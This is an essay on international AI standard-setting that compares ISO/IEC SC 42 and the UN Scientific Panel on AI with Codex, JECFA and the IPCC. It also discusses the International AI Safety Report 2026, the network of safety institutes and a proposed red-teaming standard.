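A food additive is the same substance in every country and from year to year, and toxicologists can measure a dose and look for the level at which harm begins. AI has no comparable unit of dose, so experts could not calculate an "acceptable daily intake" of a chatbot's advice. A model's effects also depend on its tools, users and surroundings, and its developer may change it from one week to the next.

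FAO and WHO support both JECFA and Codex, so they can pass questions from Codex committees to JECFA's experts, whereas the UN has no such authority over ISO and IEC. Trade law also names a standards body for food safety but not for AI.

Separating science from standards has not solved every problem in food either. Food Safety Magazine's *Codex Alimentarius Commission* reports that, after a 2002 evaluation by FAO and WHO, the Commission recognised the need for more timely standards, a stronger scientific base and more participation by developing countries. *Why Would International Administrative Activity Be Any Less Legitimate*, a legal study, adds that the political nature of Codex's work and the legal effect of its standards raise questions about its legitimacy. The study also argues that critics should compare Codex with the performance of national authorities before judging it, advice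 that applies equally to SC 42.

### Climate: one set of methods for countries, another for companies

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is best known for assessing research, but it also writes methods for calculating greenhouse gas emissions. It published its first guidelines for national inventories in the 1990s. Countries that report their emissions under the Paris Agreement must use the 2006 edition.

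The basic formula is simple:

emissions = activity × emission factor

The activity might be the amount of fuel a country burns. For natural gas, the IPCC's default factor is 56.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule of energy. A country with better data can replace the default with its own factor and use a more detailed method.

ISO 14064, published in 2006, serves other users. Its three parts cover emissions from organisations, emission cuts from individual projects, and how claims about either are checked. If the hospital burns 20 terajoules of gas a year, it can use the same IPCC factor and report 20 × 56.1 = 1,122 tonnes. It must also decide which indirect emissions, such as those of its suppliers, are significant enough to include. An outside verifier can then check the report.

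The two sets of methods have coexisted because governments rely on the IPCC's guidelines to report to each other, while companies use ISO 14064 to report to customers, investors or regulators. ISO does not need to calculate how much a tonne of methane warms the planet, because companies can use the IPCC's figure. For methane from fossil fuels, that figure is now about 30 times the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide over 100 years.

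A similar arrangement for AI might let governments report incidents to each other using a method that scientists have reviewed, while companies record incidents according to an SC 42 standard. Both methods could use the same definitions of "incident" and "serious harm".

But emissions are easier to assess than AI risks. A tonne of methane has the same effect on the climate wherever it escapes, so adding up tonnes makes sense. There is no meaningful way to add 50 missed emergencies in a hospital to one successful cyberattack and a million misleading answers. The chemistry of natural gas also doesn't change, whereas a method for testing AI may need to change within a year. And no treaty obliges most countries to report AI incidents to each other.

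The UN Scientific Panel also has a narrower job than the IPCC. It may publish assessments and briefs but has no mandate to write methods for governments to use. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which is slow but makes it harder for them to dismiss the results later. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, April 2025) proposed a faster version, in which a council of 40 states would approve the AI panel's annual report and could change its wording by a two-thirds majority.

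The General Assembly did not create such a council, and the Panel had full discretion over its first report. This prevents a majority of governments from overriding a finding they dislike. It also means no government has endorsed the findings, so SC 42's national bodies have less reason to treat them as settled.

### What the *International AI Safety Report* says about standards

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to advise on it. Like the UN Panel, the report does not recommend policies. It covers only general-purpose AI, not single-purpose models such as the hospital's.

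According to the report, 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents explain how the companies plan to manage severe risks from their most capable models. The companies define risk levels differently, test at different intervals and promise different responses. The report found that the frameworks did not yet fully align with international risk management standards. Unlike operators in aviation or nuclear power, the companies typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk. There were also no standardised external audits, and no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

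This could be read as a list of work for SC 42. Researchers cited in the report by Bengio and colleagues argue that outside audits and standardisation could strengthen risk management. But according to the report, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, measurable assurances that a system will avoid particular harmful behaviour, which makes safety tests harder to standardise.

Good test results may also fail to predict how a model behaves in use. In one medical study that the report cites, models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Those models would have met a standard that required only a high score.

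The report supports many of the UN Panel's conclusions, but the two are not fully independent. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the Panel, and two of the report's senior advisers, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are also Panel members. The Panel also cites the report as a source for its own central point, the evidence dilemma.

### Could safety institutes supply the standards?

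Government institutes that test advanced AI have some of the knowledge that SC 42 lacks. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes (2024)* expected them to contribute to existing standards bodies and to use their expertise and money to make standard-setting better and faster. Fort's 2024 paper compared and rated three ways to do this.

| Who would write the standards | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable subject |
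|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes from the EU and ten mostly allied countries | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The same group, or the United States alone, with China | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42, with advice from the institutes | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for examining how models work |

The ratings are Fort's own judgements, not measurements, but they show a real trade-off, since the group that can move fastest leaves out most of the world. She proposes using all three, with the institutes keeping the work consistent. Texts from the smaller groups could later go to SC 42 to become international standards.

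Events since then have come closest to the first option. The institutes' network, which NIST's centre for AI standards founded in 2024, has ten members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya, Britain and the United States, but not China. In December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network published areas of agreement on automated tests in February 2026 and completed its first guidance later that year. The guidance explains how to choose benchmarks, compare results fairly and draw out a model's real capabilities.

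That is much faster than the 40 months that SC 42 needed for ISO/IEC 42001. But the guidance covers how to test and does not set the results that should stop a release, so the network has not taken up Fort's example of safety thresholds. The British institute, AISI, writes that progress will require continued coordination with standards bodies.

Secrecy limits what the institutes can pass on. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible but should withhold sensitive material, such as test data on biological weapons. SC 42 could not publish such data in a standard, but it could describe how to choose testers, protect the data and report the results, and leave the data with the institutes.

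Singapore has already proposed a standard on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, to SC 42, which considered it at its April 2026 plenary in Singapore, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). Singapore also has a safety institute in the network, so its experts can bring the network's experience to a committee where China has a vote.

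### What each side could give the other

The Panel could tell SC 42 which tests predict how systems behave in use, which safeguards are supported by evidence, and where the evidence is too weak to justify a requirement. It could also warn the committee when progress has made a standard outdated, so that members need not wait for the next review.

SC 42 could give the Panel common terms and, more importantly, better data. If thousands of organisations recorded incidents and test results in the same format and shared them with researchers, the Panel would have far more evidence on whether governance measures work. SC 42 would have to require this sharing, or governments would have to ask for it.

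No formal channel exists for either kind of help. The UN's advisory body proposed a standards exchange that would have been one, but it became a database. The Panel's plans mention tasks from member states but not requests from standards bodies.

A member state would not need a new treaty to ask the Panel a question on SC 42's behalf. SC 42 could also invite the Panel's secretariat to comment on drafts as a liaison organisation. The Codex criteria would help keep requests to a number that the Panel's members can handle alongside their other jobs.

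Red teaming would be a good first subject. Bengio and colleagues report that research has cast doubt on whether it gives reliable, reproducible results, because the results depend on who the testers are, what instructions they get and how many attempts they make. Before settling the text of ISO/IEC 42119-8, SC 42 could ask the Panel which of these factors matter most. Under the present rules, national bodies can approve that text without considering the research.
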